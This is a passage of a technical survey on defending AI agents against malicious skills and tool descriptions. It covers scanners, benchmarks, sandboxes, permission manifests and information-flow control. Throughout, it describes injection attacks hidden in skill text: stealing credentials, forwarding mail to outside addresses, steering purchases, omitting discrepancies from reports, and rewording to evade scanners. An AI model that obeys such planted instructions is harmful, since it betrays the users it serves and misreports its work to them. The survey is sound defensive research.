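Security companies and researchers have built scanners specifically for agent extensions, mostly for skills. These scanners try to predict what an agent would do with an extension, rather than only matching its text and code against static rules. Some use a language model to judge the text. Others link a skill's instructions to its configuration and code, or run the skill in a sandbox that tracks sensitive data.

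### Asking a language model to judge the text

An LLM judge is a language model that receives an extension's text with a list of criteria and returns a verdict. ClawScan, the LLM judge in Saha and colleagues' local replica of ClawHub's vetting process, checks a skill's purpose, the scope of its instructions, how it installs software, whether the credentials it requests are proportionate to its task, and whether it seeks elevated or lasting access.

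A judge of this kind could detect that an invoice skill doesn't need to send payment confirmations to a fixed outside address. A keyword rule can't compare what a skill does with what it needs to do. But like other package scanners, the judge has no information about the user's setting.

An LLM-based scanner's results also depend on the model it uses. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several scanners on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills. AI-Infra-Guard, an LLM-based scanner from Tencent, found 94.0% of the malicious skills with GPT-5.4 but only 61.5% with GPT-OSS-120B.

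LLM judges often have little to go on except a skill's own explanation. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* describes a script in Anthropic's official skills for Office documents that injects code into an office program. This looks highly suspicious, but an accompanying note explains that some sandboxes block the program's normal way of communicating. Cisco's LLM analyser accepted the explanation and rated the script low risk, while one of Cisco's pattern rules rated it medium. The explanation was true, but the analyser had no independent way to check it. Trail of Bits also showed in June 2026 that malicious skills can pass scanners of this kind after being reworded or rearranged.

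### Detection rates on MalSkillBench

Guo and colleagues ran 12 scanner configurations on MalSkillBench, which contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. A language model generated 3,214 of the malicious skills, 703 came from public sources, and 27 came from the scanners' own test files. The scanners from Cisco and the software company Sentry can run with static rules alone or with a language model added.

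The table shows seven of the configurations. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious.

| Scanner | Malicious skills found | Benign skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, static | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) | 78.5% |
| Cisco, with LLM | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) | 71.4% |
| Sentry, static | 28.7% | 548 (13.7%) | 67.3% |
| Sentry, with LLM | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) | 80.5% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) | 84.6% |
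| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) | 93.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) | 99.5% |

Adding an LLM made both scanners find far more malicious skills, but it nearly quadrupled Cisco's false alarms. Guo and colleagues attribute the false alarms to benign skills that install helper programs, run commands or request access tokens for good reasons. Sentry's LLM version found more malicious skills than Cisco's and raised fewer false alarms. Sentry's version used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Cisco's used GPT-5.4-mini, so the choice of model may account for some of the difference.

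Attacks written entirely as instructions were harder to detect than malicious code. Cisco's static scanner found 18.7% of the instruction attacks and 46.9% of the malicious code, AI-Infra-Guard found 74.8% and 99.2%, and the LLM version of Cisco's scanner found 83.1% and 96.5%. Sentry's LLM version found 97.6% of the instruction attacks, so the results don't support the statement in the paper's abstract that even the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection.

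The benchmark used GPT-5.4-mini to help select which generated text attacks worked well enough to include, and Cisco's scanner and AI-Infra-Guard both used the same model as their judge. This overlap may have affected the figures by making the attacks easier for those two scanners to recognise.

VirusTotal's four false alarms also probably understate how often it flags benign skills. The benign skills came from ClawHub and had already passed its security screening, which includes VirusTotal. Any benign skill that VirusTotal wrongly blocked would have been unlikely to reach the test set.

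The ranking changes considerably on the 703 skills from public sources. VirusTotal detected 87.9% of them, compared with 74.0% for AI-Infra-Guard, because most deliver ordinary malware. VirusTotal found 99.3% of the malware-delivery skills but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. A company that judged scanners by their record against known campaigns could therefore choose one that misses most other attacks.

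### What an alarm means when malicious skills are rare

Almost half the skills in the benchmark are malicious, far more than in a real registry. The precision figures therefore overstate how often an alarm would be correct in practice. Let π be the share of skills that are malicious, r the share of those that the scanner finds, and f the share of benign skills that it flags. Bayes' rule gives

P(malicious | alarm) = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

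Cisco's LLM version has a detection rate r of 0.927 and a false-positive rate f of 1,465/4,000, or about 0.366. Suppose a registry holds 10,000 skills and 1 in 100 is malicious. The scanner would flag about 93 of the 100 malicious skills and about 3,626 of the 9,900 benign ones. About 2.5% of the skills it flagged would be malicious, compared with 71.4% in the benchmark.

At the same 1-in-100 rate, about 1 in 25 alarms from Sentry's LLM version would be real, as would 1 in 19 from AI-Infra-Guard. Snyk's scanner would do better, at 1 in 8, but it would miss over 70% of the malicious skills. Liu and colleagues confirmed that 0.16% of the skills in their collection were malicious. At that lower rate, about 1 in 250 alarms from Cisco's LLM version would be real.

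Requiring several tools to agree reduces false alarms but lets many malicious skills through. Guo and colleagues combined Sentry's LLM version or AI-Infra-Guard with a conventional package scanner and a prompt-injection filter. When all three tools had to agree, they flagged only 1.2% to 1.6% of benign skills but caught only about 36% of malicious ones. If 1 skill in 100 were malicious, roughly 1 alarm in 5 would be real.

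Used alone, prompt-injection filters are poor scanners for skills. One filter, Attention Tracker, flagged every skill in the benchmark, including all 4,000 benign ones, and another, DataSentinel, flagged 3,979 of the benign ones.

### Permitted steps and warnings that do not block

Information about the user's setting, such as the policies in SKILL-INJECT, could in principle help a judge do better. But when Schmotz and colleagues tested LLM judges as a defence, several rejected steps that the policy permitted. A firm using one of these judges could lose a legitimate skill even after writing a policy to allow it.

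Registries also have to decide what to do with an uncertain verdict. Saha and colleagues tested this with their replica of ClawHub's vetting process, which combines a static scanner, the LLM reviewer and VirusTotal. The final verdict is clean, suspicious or malicious, whichever is the most serious that any of the three returns.

The researchers began with the 100 ClawHub skills from their ranking test and kept the 47 that were in English and had a clean verdict from all three checks. GPT-5 wrote two malicious instructions for each skill, which the researchers reviewed by hand. Each instruction was a single direct sentence related to the skill's purpose.

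The instructions in the 94 altered skills were blunt and undisguised, and none of the skills received a clean verdict. The replica classified 68.2% as malicious and the rest as suspicious. ClawHub doesn't block suspicious skills, so about 32% (30 of the 94) would have stayed available to users with a warning.

Blocking suspicious skills as well would have stopped all 94, but the test can't show how many harmless skills this would also have blocked. Saha and colleagues had discarded every original skill that was flagged, so the remaining ones could not produce false positives. The replica might also behave differently from ClawHub's own system, though the researchers checked its verdicts against ClawHub's reports.

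### Linking instructions, configuration and code

An attacker may spread an attack over several files in a skill, each of which looks harmless. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill presented as a tool for fixing remote-access problems. Its SKILL.md contains an instruction to prepare a diagnostic bundle. A configuration file specifies a folder, an upload address and a command that copies the user's cloud credentials into the folder. A script then uploads the folder's contents. Diagnostic tools often collect and upload files, so the theft becomes clear only when someone connects the copied credentials to the upload.

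The MalSkills scanner makes this connection in three stages:

1. It searches every file for security-sensitive operations, such as reading a file, running a command or contacting a server. Fixed rules find operations in code, and an LLM finds those that the prose implies.
2. It identifies what each operation acts on and builds a graph of how data moves between them. In the example, the graph links the credentials to the upload through the shared folder.
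3. It checks the graph for known malicious patterns and uses an LLM to assess suspicious sequences that the patterns don't cover.

MalSkills achieved an F1 score of 93% on 200 skills and flagged 5% of the benign ones. With other language models, its F1 score fell to as low as 76%.

Zhao and colleagues take this approach further by translating a skill's prose into a simple program. Their scanner, SCS, divides SKILL.md into steps, and an LLM turns each step into zero or more operations from a fixed list. The sentence about copying payment confirmations might become:

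- v₁ = invoke_tool("payment", …)
- send_email(records address, subject, v₁)

The variable v₁ makes it explicit that the payment tool's output goes into the email. SCS checks the generated program for errors and joins it to a similar representation of the skill's scripts. It then gives each variable a trust level t from 0 (trusted) to 3 (untrusted), a sensitivity level s from 0 (public) to 4 (secret), and a set c of the kinds of operation that produced it. When an operation combines two values, the result takes the more cautious level of each:

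(t₁, s₁, c₁) ⊔ (t₂, s₂, c₂) = (max(t₁, t₂), max(s₁, s₂), c₁ ∪ c₂)

For example, if a script merges a public template (s = 0) with a password file (s = 4), the result has s = 4. A fixed rule reports a risk if data with s ≥ 3 goes into a network request. In the invoice example, SCS could follow the payment confirmation to the email, but it would report a leak only if it rated the confirmation as sensitive.

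The LLM mainly translates, and fixed rules make most of the security decisions. Zhao and colleagues tested the translation on 400 steps from real skills, and the five models they used got 92.5% to 94.5% of them completely right. On the set of 234 skills, SCS found 95.2% of the malicious ones on average, with a precision of 80.2%. These averages imply that it flagged about 24% of the benign skills.

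In the same test, MalSkills found 93.7% of the malicious skills, but its precision was 61.8% and its F1 score 74.2%. It must have flagged about 60% of the benign skills, 12 times the rate in its developers' own test. The two tests used different benign skills, and Zhao and colleagues did not run MalSkills with the model that gave the best result in the original test. Each team's scanner had the highest F1 score in its own comparison, so neither result is a good substitute for an independent test.

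Results from real registries are better than the base-rate calculation suggests. SCS flagged 2,473 of 66,157 ClawHub skills. After running the flagged skills and reviewing them by hand, researchers confirmed 627 as malicious, or about 1 in 4. MalSkills flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries, and researchers confirmed 400 of them as malicious by hand, or nearly 2 in 3.

A likely reason is that the benchmarks use unusually difficult benign skills. SCS flagged 24% of the benign skills in its benchmark, but at most about 3% of the ClawHub skills that reviewers did not confirm as malicious. MalSkillBench uses the 4,000 most downloaded skills as benign examples, and Zhao and colleagues took some of theirs from the most installed. The figure of 1 in 40 alarms being real may therefore be too low for a whole registry, but it may be about right for the popular skills that people mostly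 install.

The share of alarms that are real also falls as a registry removes malicious skills. The 627 confirmed cases made up 0.95% of the ClawHub snapshot from 20 April 2026. By 15 July, only 23 were still identifiable in the registry. Neither registry study measured how many malicious skills its scanner missed.

### Running the skill with marked data

The third approach is to run the skill and watch what happens. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillDetonate, a sandbox that installs the skill in an ordinary coding agent and records the files, programs and network connections that follow. If the skill writes new instructions during the run, the sandbox passes those to the agent too.

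To track sensitive data, SkillDetonate replaces it with markers:

1. The agent, or a script it runs, tries to read a sensitive file, such as a login key. The sandbox returns a unique marker instead of the real contents.
2. If the marker later appears in something the agent writes, the data must have come from that file, because the agent had no other way to get the marker.
3. Once a program has read marked data, the sandbox treats every file that the program writes afterwards as marked, even if the program has compressed or encrypted the data.
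4. The sandbox reports a violation if marked data goes to an outside address that isn't on an approved list.

A separate rule allows the agent to write only to approved folders after it has read the skill. The sandbox also reports any program the agent then installs or runs from an untrusted source.

Tracking the data reduces false alarms. When the researchers switched it off, the share of benign skills flagged rose from 2% to 16%, while the detection rate fell only from 96.7% to 95.8%. Without the markers, a skill that reads a credential and contacts an unrelated server looks the same as one that sends the credential there.

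The 96.7% is the average for 150 synthetic attacks, each tested in its original form and in two disguised versions. Adding a fourth version, disguised with another team's method, lowered the average to 94.8%. On real malicious skills from MalSkillBench, the average over three versions was 87.3%.

SkillDetonate detected 87.6% of the real-world skills in their original form, but this figure excludes some difficult cases. Ji and colleagues kept only 622 of the 703 real skills, those whose harmful effect was visible to the operating system and could be reproduced in a Linux sandbox. If the 81 excluded skills all counted as misses, the rate would be about 78%.

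If 1 skill in 100 is malicious, a detection rate of 87.3% and a false-alarm rate of 2% mean that about 3 alarms in 10 would be real. This would be a large improvement over most of the scanners in MalSkillBench, but the 2% comes from very few skills. The test seems to have used 50 benign skills in three versions each, and only one of the original versions raised an alarm. With 1 false alarm in 50, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 10%. At 10%, only about 1 alarm in 12 would be real.

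Most misses of real attacks happened because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. The skill did nothing harmful in the sandbox, although it might with a more compliant agent. Others failed because they needed an account, an access key or a server that was no longer running. The invoice skill, which needs a mailbox and a payment tool, would have the same problem.

SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. Ji and colleagues consider this acceptable for a check that runs once before installation, but a single run doesn't cover text that changes later.

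### Effects that leave nothing to record

A sandbox can detect an attack only if the attack changes files, programs or network traffic in a way that breaks a rule. If the invoice skill only made the agent prefer one payment service, or leave a changed account number out of its report, the sandbox would record an ordinary connection or report.

SkillDetonate's results don't cover such attacks. Ji and colleagues excluded social-engineering attacks from the synthetic set and included only real skills with an effect that the operating system could record. The 97% and 87% detection rates therefore apply only to attacks with such effects.

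Translating the text into a program doesn't solve this either. SCS generates no operation for a step that only describes or formats something, and Zhao and colleagues give an instruction to write a concise summary as an example. SCS would probably also generate no operation for a rule to keep the payment report short and omit discrepancies the agent has resolved. The rule could then change what the clerk learns without appearing in the graph SCS analyses.

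An LLM judge receives the rule but may not recognise the harm. Of the MalSkillBench skills designed to put biased or false content into an agent's answers, the LLM version of Cisco's scanner detected 32.1% and AI-Infra-Guard detected 35.8%. The LLM version of Sentry's scanner detected more than 91%, but it also flagged almost a quarter of benign skills. The generator for these attacks also drew on known jailbreaks and prompt injections, which may be easier to recognise than a rule about short reports. Guo and colleagues point out that benign skills also give the agent a role, a response policy and goals for its output. A judge that rejected every rule about what to report would therefore reject many benign skills.

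## Limiting what an extension's text can make an agent do

A harmful sentence may get past every scanner, so some defences work without recognising it. They keep approved text from changing, tell the model whose instructions take precedence, fix the agent's plan in advance, or check its actions from outside the model.

### Keeping approved text from changing

When a user approves a tool, the client can store a hash of its definition. It recomputes the hash whenever the server sends the definition, and if the hash has changed, it withholds the tool until someone approves the new text. This practice, known as pinning, stops a rug pull if the hash covers everything the model reads, including a tool's parameter descriptions and every file in a skill's folder.

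MCP leaves it to the client to check that a definition is unchanged. *MCP-38* attributes rug pulls to the protocol's lack of a built-in check. Some add-on software provides one. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, a scanner called MCP-Scan enforces pinning for trusted tools.

Skills need the same protection. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) points out that an updated skill may enter later runs without review. Skills are easier to pin in one respect, because a skill is a folder on the user's machine and the agent can keep using the approved version while someone reads the update. The owner of a remote tool server can replace the old version at any time, and the client can then only accept the new definition or stop using the tool.

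Signing adds proof of origin. In the *ETDI* proposal, a tool's provider signs the whole definition, including its description, version number and required permissions, and the client verifies the signature. The definition can also contain a hash of the specification of the tool's underlying interface, so a change to that interface shows up even if the description stays the same. A valid signature shows that the definition wasn't altered in transit. Signing can also expose a clone if the user knows whose signature to expect.

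Neither a hash nor a signature is evidence of good intent. If the invoice skill's author included the request for copies of payment confirmations from the start, pinning preserves that request and the author's signature covers it. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the equivalent problem with code. Their signed tool for reading scanned documents kept data from earlier calls and added it to its next request to a permitted server. The data leaked in all three trials, even with signature checks and a pinned publisher key.

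Pinning also does not cover text outside the package. In AIR's experiment with the landing-page skill, the attack came from a linked web page, so the hash of every file in the skill would still have matched.

A curated registry adds a person's judgement about what a skill is for. Trail of Bits advises organisations to run their own collections of vetted skills, pin exact versions, and control who can add or update them. It strongly discourages using public marketplaces for agents in sensitive settings. The advice comes from experience with conventional software, and the company reports no test of how many attacks it would stop. Curators can also be fooled, as the maintainers who accepted AIR's skill were.

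### Ranking the sources of instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains models to resolve conflicts between instructions. The operator's system message takes precedence over the user's request, which takes precedence over text that tools return. Other methods try to separate instructions from data altogether. Schmotz and colleagues cite two: Spotlighting, which marks outside text with special delimiters or encodings, and Meta SecAlign, which trains a model not to carry out any instruction in the data part of its prompt.

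These methods suit emails and web pages, which an agent usually only needs to report on. Schmotz and colleagues argue that the methods fit skills poorly because a skill is made of instructions. Skills often describe procedures for systems the model has no information about. Judging whether a step in such a procedure is legitimate may require the organisation's own security rules.

Ranking skills above data would let the agent follow them, but it would also give higher priority to an attacker's sentence inside a skill. Li and colleagues note that the skill format already gives skills the operator's authority, without the confirmation of each action that MCP clients may require.

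Ranking instructions can still help when a higher-ranked rule forbids what the skill asks for. SKILL-INJECT roughly tested this with policies that forbade certain actions, and agents still carried out about a quarter of the forbidden actions on average across three models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) concludes that defences based on prompting or training a model are generally heuristic and provide no guarantees.

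### Fixing the plan in advance

The design patterns paper therefore assumes that an attacker can fool the model. Its guiding principle is that untrusted input an agent has read must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Three of its six patterns lead up to CaMeL, a system Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the list has one call to read the calendar, followed by one to email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the email's text.

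The dual-LLM pattern uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, ordinary software stores it in a variable. The privileged model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents.

In the code-then-execute pattern, which CaMeL implements, the model writes a complete program from the user's request. For the clerk's request to pay last week's invoices, the program might look like this:

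```
for mail in find_invoices(last_week):
    supplier, amount = quarantined_model(mail)
    account = supplier_list[supplier]
    pay(supplier, account, amount)
```

The cleaning company's email about a new bank account has no effect here because the program takes account numbers from the firm's supplier list. A false invoice could still give the wrong amount or name another supplier. But no email could make the program send data to a stranger, because the program has no step for sending anything.

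Having an agent follow a program written in advance makes it more secure but limits what it can do. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), which applies this approach to agents that use websites, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find an email from their boss and follow its instructions. No program written in advance can carry out this request, because the steps depend on the email.

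### Skills are meant to change the plan

Schmotz and colleagues object that these designs assume a trusted source, such as the user's request, can determine the agent's actions in advance. But a skill exists to supply steps the request leaves out, such as how to check the clerk's invoices.

A skill can contribute only if the model reads it before writing its program, but then the skill's author can get the model to add a line that emails every confirmation to the records address. The system would then run that line reliably and even prevent other people's emails from interfering with it.

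Poisoned tool descriptions cause a similar problem. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) states that its system, FIDES, assumes tool descriptions are trusted. FIDES's guarantees therefore don't cover the calculator that redirected email or the currency converter in the invoice example.

One possible defense is to convert the skill into a plan once, before use, and have someone check it. *SIGIL* (2026) compiles a skill into a graph of typed instructions that shows the order of steps and the data passing between them. In one example, a skill handles patient data, and every path in the graph to a third-party service requires a successful check of the service's data agreement first. Software can validate such a graph without running the agent.

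For the invoice skill, the graph would contain an email step with a fixed outside address, which should be easier to notice than a sentence in a long file. However, SIGIL builds the graph from the skill's own requirements, so a faithful translation would include the attacker's step, and someone who knows the firm's real archive address would still have to reject it. SIGIL is designed for reliable and efficient execution. Exposing malicious steps is a possible use that has not been measured.

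### Restricting where data goes

A system can restrict how data moves even when it cannot fix the plan in advance. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and checking them before each tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two usual kinds: integrity labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels, which mark it as public or secret.

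Costa and colleagues also describe a more detailed confidentiality label, the set R of people allowed to read a piece of data. When an agent combines two pieces, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

R(a combined with b) = R(a) ∩ R(b)

Suppose the clerk, the accountant and the cleaning company may read a payment confirmation, but only the clerk and the accountant may read the supplier list. Only the clerk and the accountant may then read a summary based on both, so the policy check would stop the agent from sending it to the cleaning company. The check would also stop the agent from sending a confirmation to the attacker's records address, which is not among the permitted readers of either document. It would block that address even if the skill called it "our archive", as long as the firm sets the labels and the skill cannot edit them.

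Integrity labels work less well with skills. In FIDES, an agent whose context contains untrusted data may not take a consequential action, such as emailing an outside address. If the firm labels the skill untrusted, the agent would be unable to make payments after reading it, but labeling it trusted also makes the attacker's sentence trusted. Confidentiality labels avoid this problem because whether data may be sent depends on the data and the recipient, regardless of who suggested sending it.

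FIDES reduces the loss of useful work by hiding untrusted data in variables and letting a quarantined model extract values of a fixed type, such as yes or no. On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, it stopped every attack when the researchers supplied appropriate policies. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner using GPT-4o and 16% more using the reasoning model o1. Without policy checks, its extra mechanisms reduced task completion by 6.3% compared with the basic planner, and practical attacks succeeded.

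These results do not show how FIDES would handle a malicious skill. AgentDojo places its attacks in the data that tools return, while an instruction-based attack is in the skill or tool description, which FIDES treats as trusted.

A list of permitted destinations is simpler than labels but less precise. Aun and colleagues generated 91 versions of malicious tool code and checked which ones such a list would stop. It blocked all 71 that sent data to the attacker's server and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted server. Such a list would also fail to stop a skill from uploading files to the attacker's account on a file-sharing service the firm uses. To block that upload, the rule must check the account as well as the server.

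Labels can also be wrong if a tool is dishonest. Aun and colleagues explain that CaMeL and FIDES label a tool's reply mainly by which tool produced it and what the current call contained. A tool that secretly stores data from one call can therefore return it in a later call under the wrong label. In one of their tests, CaMeL labelled such a reply as public.

Confidentiality rules do little to protect payments. Sending money to the wrong account reveals almost no confidential information, so preventing it requires a rule that restricts the payment itself.

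### Permissions for each skill

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs for its job. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to skills through a manifest, a file that lists what a skill may do, much as an Android app declares its permissions. Each entry allows an action, denies it or requires the user's confirmation, and can add conditions, such as limiting file access to one folder.

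SkillGuard enforces the manifest outside the agent's model. Before each tool call, it works out which permission the call needs and checks whether the manifest grants it. Shell commands are harder to classify because one command can do many things, so a second language model reads the command and any scripts it runs, then lists the permissions required. This analysis still depends on a model's judgement, but not that of the agent that read the skill. If the analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

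In one test, a skill for editing Word documents contained an instruction to run a backup script, which sent the document to an outside server. SkillGuard blocked the script because the manifest had no permission for sending data to the web, so it didn't have to judge whether the script was really for backup.

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 skills from SKILL-INJECT with three agents. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, and the share of users' tasks completed in runs with contextual injections, each first without SkillGuard and then with it.

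| Agent and model | Contextual attacks | Plainly harmful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard stopped about 42% of the contextual attacks that had worked without it and about half of the plainly harmful ones. Task completion fell by an average of 6.5 percentage points, entirely because Codex finished 32 of 41 tasks with SkillGuard, compared with 40 without it. The researchers suggest that some manifests lacked permissions that legitimate steps needed. Too few attacks worked on Haiku without SkillGuard to show whether it helped.

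SkillGuard also used 24.7% more tokens on average. Codex's average running time rose from 190 to 365 seconds, partly because it tended to make a new plan after a refusal. Claude Code's average fell from 338 to 193 seconds because it tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked an action.

Pan and colleagues describe the protection they measured as a lower bound because their tests approved every request that the manifest declared, and a real user might refuse some. But the way they made the manifests favours the defence, because two of the researchers wrote each one after inspecting the clean version of the skill. In a public registry, the skill's author would probably write the manifest, and an attacker could declare that the skill needs web access for backups. The results are therefore more relevant to an organisation that writes or reviews its own manifests than to a public registry.

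Many of the attacks that got through used permissions the skill legitimately had. One told an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an address "for monitoring". Forwarding needs the same permissions as sending ordinary mail, so SkillGuard had no basis for blocking it. Another told the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a document, which needs only the file access required for any edit. The researchers suggest restricting network permissions to particular domains or addresses. That could block some outgoing data, but it would not stop an agent from changing the words.

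### Limiting access to the current task

A skill may need a permission for one task and not for another. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, therefore define excess privilege in relation to the user's request. Among actions that involve sensitive access or outside effects, an action a is over-privileged for request p if the request does not authorise it or the task can be completed without it:

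OverPrivileged(a, p) = not Authorised(a, p) or Unnecessary(a, p)

SkillScope tests whether an action is unnecessary by running the skill twice, once as written and once without the action. A language model then judges whether the second run still did what the user wanted. Wu and colleagues confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or nearly 1 in 10. One skill tracked the user's work sessions and charted them, but it also had the agent send the report and details of the machine to an outside Telegram account.

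This definition would flag the invoice skill's extra emails, since the clerk never asked for copies and the payments work without them. It would also flag a legitimate archiving step that the clerk had not mentioned. To allow such steps, a standing policy has to count as authorisation, as well as the clerk's request.

SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the agent performs an over-privileged action only when the user's request calls for it. In tests on 95 skills, this reduced the number of cases in which such an action ran by 88.6%, from 472 to 54, and all 249 legitimate tasks still worked. When the researchers deleted the actions instead, only 144 of the tasks could be completed, because a step that is excessive for one request is often needed for another.

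However, SkillScope relies on the agent's model to enforce these limits. It writes the conditions into SKILL.md, and the model decides whether they apply. Wu and colleagues report that some over-privileged actions remained because the agent missed a condition among the surrounding text. A firm could use SkillScope's analysis to write better permissions, but it would still need something like SkillGuard to enforce them.

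Other systems also control tool calls. Pan and colleagues describe Progent, which checks each call against programmable rules, and AgentBound, which enforces manifests for MCP servers rather than skills. *MCP-DPT* lists MCP Guardian, a gateway that manages access to tools and can require approval.

Several other proposals are still only recommendations. Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating skills as untrusted by default, giving each one only the privileges it needs, and requiring authorisation that considers the context before any action with outside effects. They tested none of these measures. U.Today reports that the security company CertiK likewise recommends running third-party skills in a sandbox by default and enforcing permissions for each skill. CertiK's experiment showed that a malicious skill could get past ClawHub's review, which supports the case for such controls, but it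 did not measure how well they work.

### The invoice agent under a payee allow-list

Suppose the firm puts a simple rule in its payment service. The service keeps a list L of approved pairs, each consisting of a supplier and an account number, and accepts a payment only if

(supplier, account) ∈ L

The agent can read the list but not change it. If it tries to pay a new account, the service holds the payment and requests approval from a person at the firm, showing them the old and new account numbers from its own records. Nothing in the agent's context window can count as approval.

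| What the attacker's text tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace a supplier's account number with the attacker's | Blocked |
| Claim that the head of finance has approved a new account | Blocked, because the service ignores the claim |
| Send payments through a "clearing account" named in another tool's description | Blocked |
| Treat a fraudulent email about new bank details as correct | Held until a person decides |
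| Pay an approved supplier twice, or too much | Still possible |
| Send payment confirmations to an outside address | Still possible |
| Choose a worse supplier among the approved ones | Still possible |
| Leave a problem out of the report to the clerk | Still possible |

The rule works the same way whether the false account number comes from a skill, a tool description or an email, and however persuasive the text is. But it protects only payments that go through this service. If the agent has another way to pay, such as a company card saved in its browser, the skill can direct it to use that instead. The firm must remove other payment methods or apply the same rule to them.

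Some of the remaining attacks need their own rules. The service could match each payment to an order and reject duplicates, which would stop most overpayments. A list of permitted recipients in the mail tool would stop the copied confirmations. The attack on the email skill showed that permission to send mail is too broad, so the rule has to cover who receives it.

An allow-list also leaves people with fewer decisions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. If the agent pays 14 invoices and one has a new account number, the clerk gets one question instead of 14. The clerk can still decide wrongly, especially if the fraudster has prepared a convincing explanation, so the firm should confirm new details with the supplier by calling a number it already has.

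Choosing a worse supplier is harder to prevent because every option is permitted. Suppose the clerk also asks the agent to book a cleaner, and the three approved companies charge €400, €430 and €520. A sentence in a skill could steer the agent to the most expensive company, and the payment would pass every check. In tests by Saha and colleagues, one promotional sentence made agents prefer one of two equivalent skills in most trials, which suggests that wording can have this kind of influence.

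The allow-list does limit the damage. If F is the set of permitted options and c(x) is the cost of option x, the attacker can make the firm overpay by at most

max c(x) − min c(x), for x in F

In this example, that is €120 per booking, assuming the companies do equally good work. Without the list, the attacker could direct the whole payment to a company that does no work. Requiring approval for any option but the cheapest would remove even the €120, but it would also interrupt the clerk whenever a better cleaner was worth the extra money.

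None of these rules controls what the agent tells the clerk. If the skill instructs the agent to leave out discrepancies, its report can omit a held payment or a more expensive choice without triggering any check on actions. The payment service can send its own list of payments and held requests directly to the clerk. That list would reveal the held payment, but not that a cheaper cleaner had been available.
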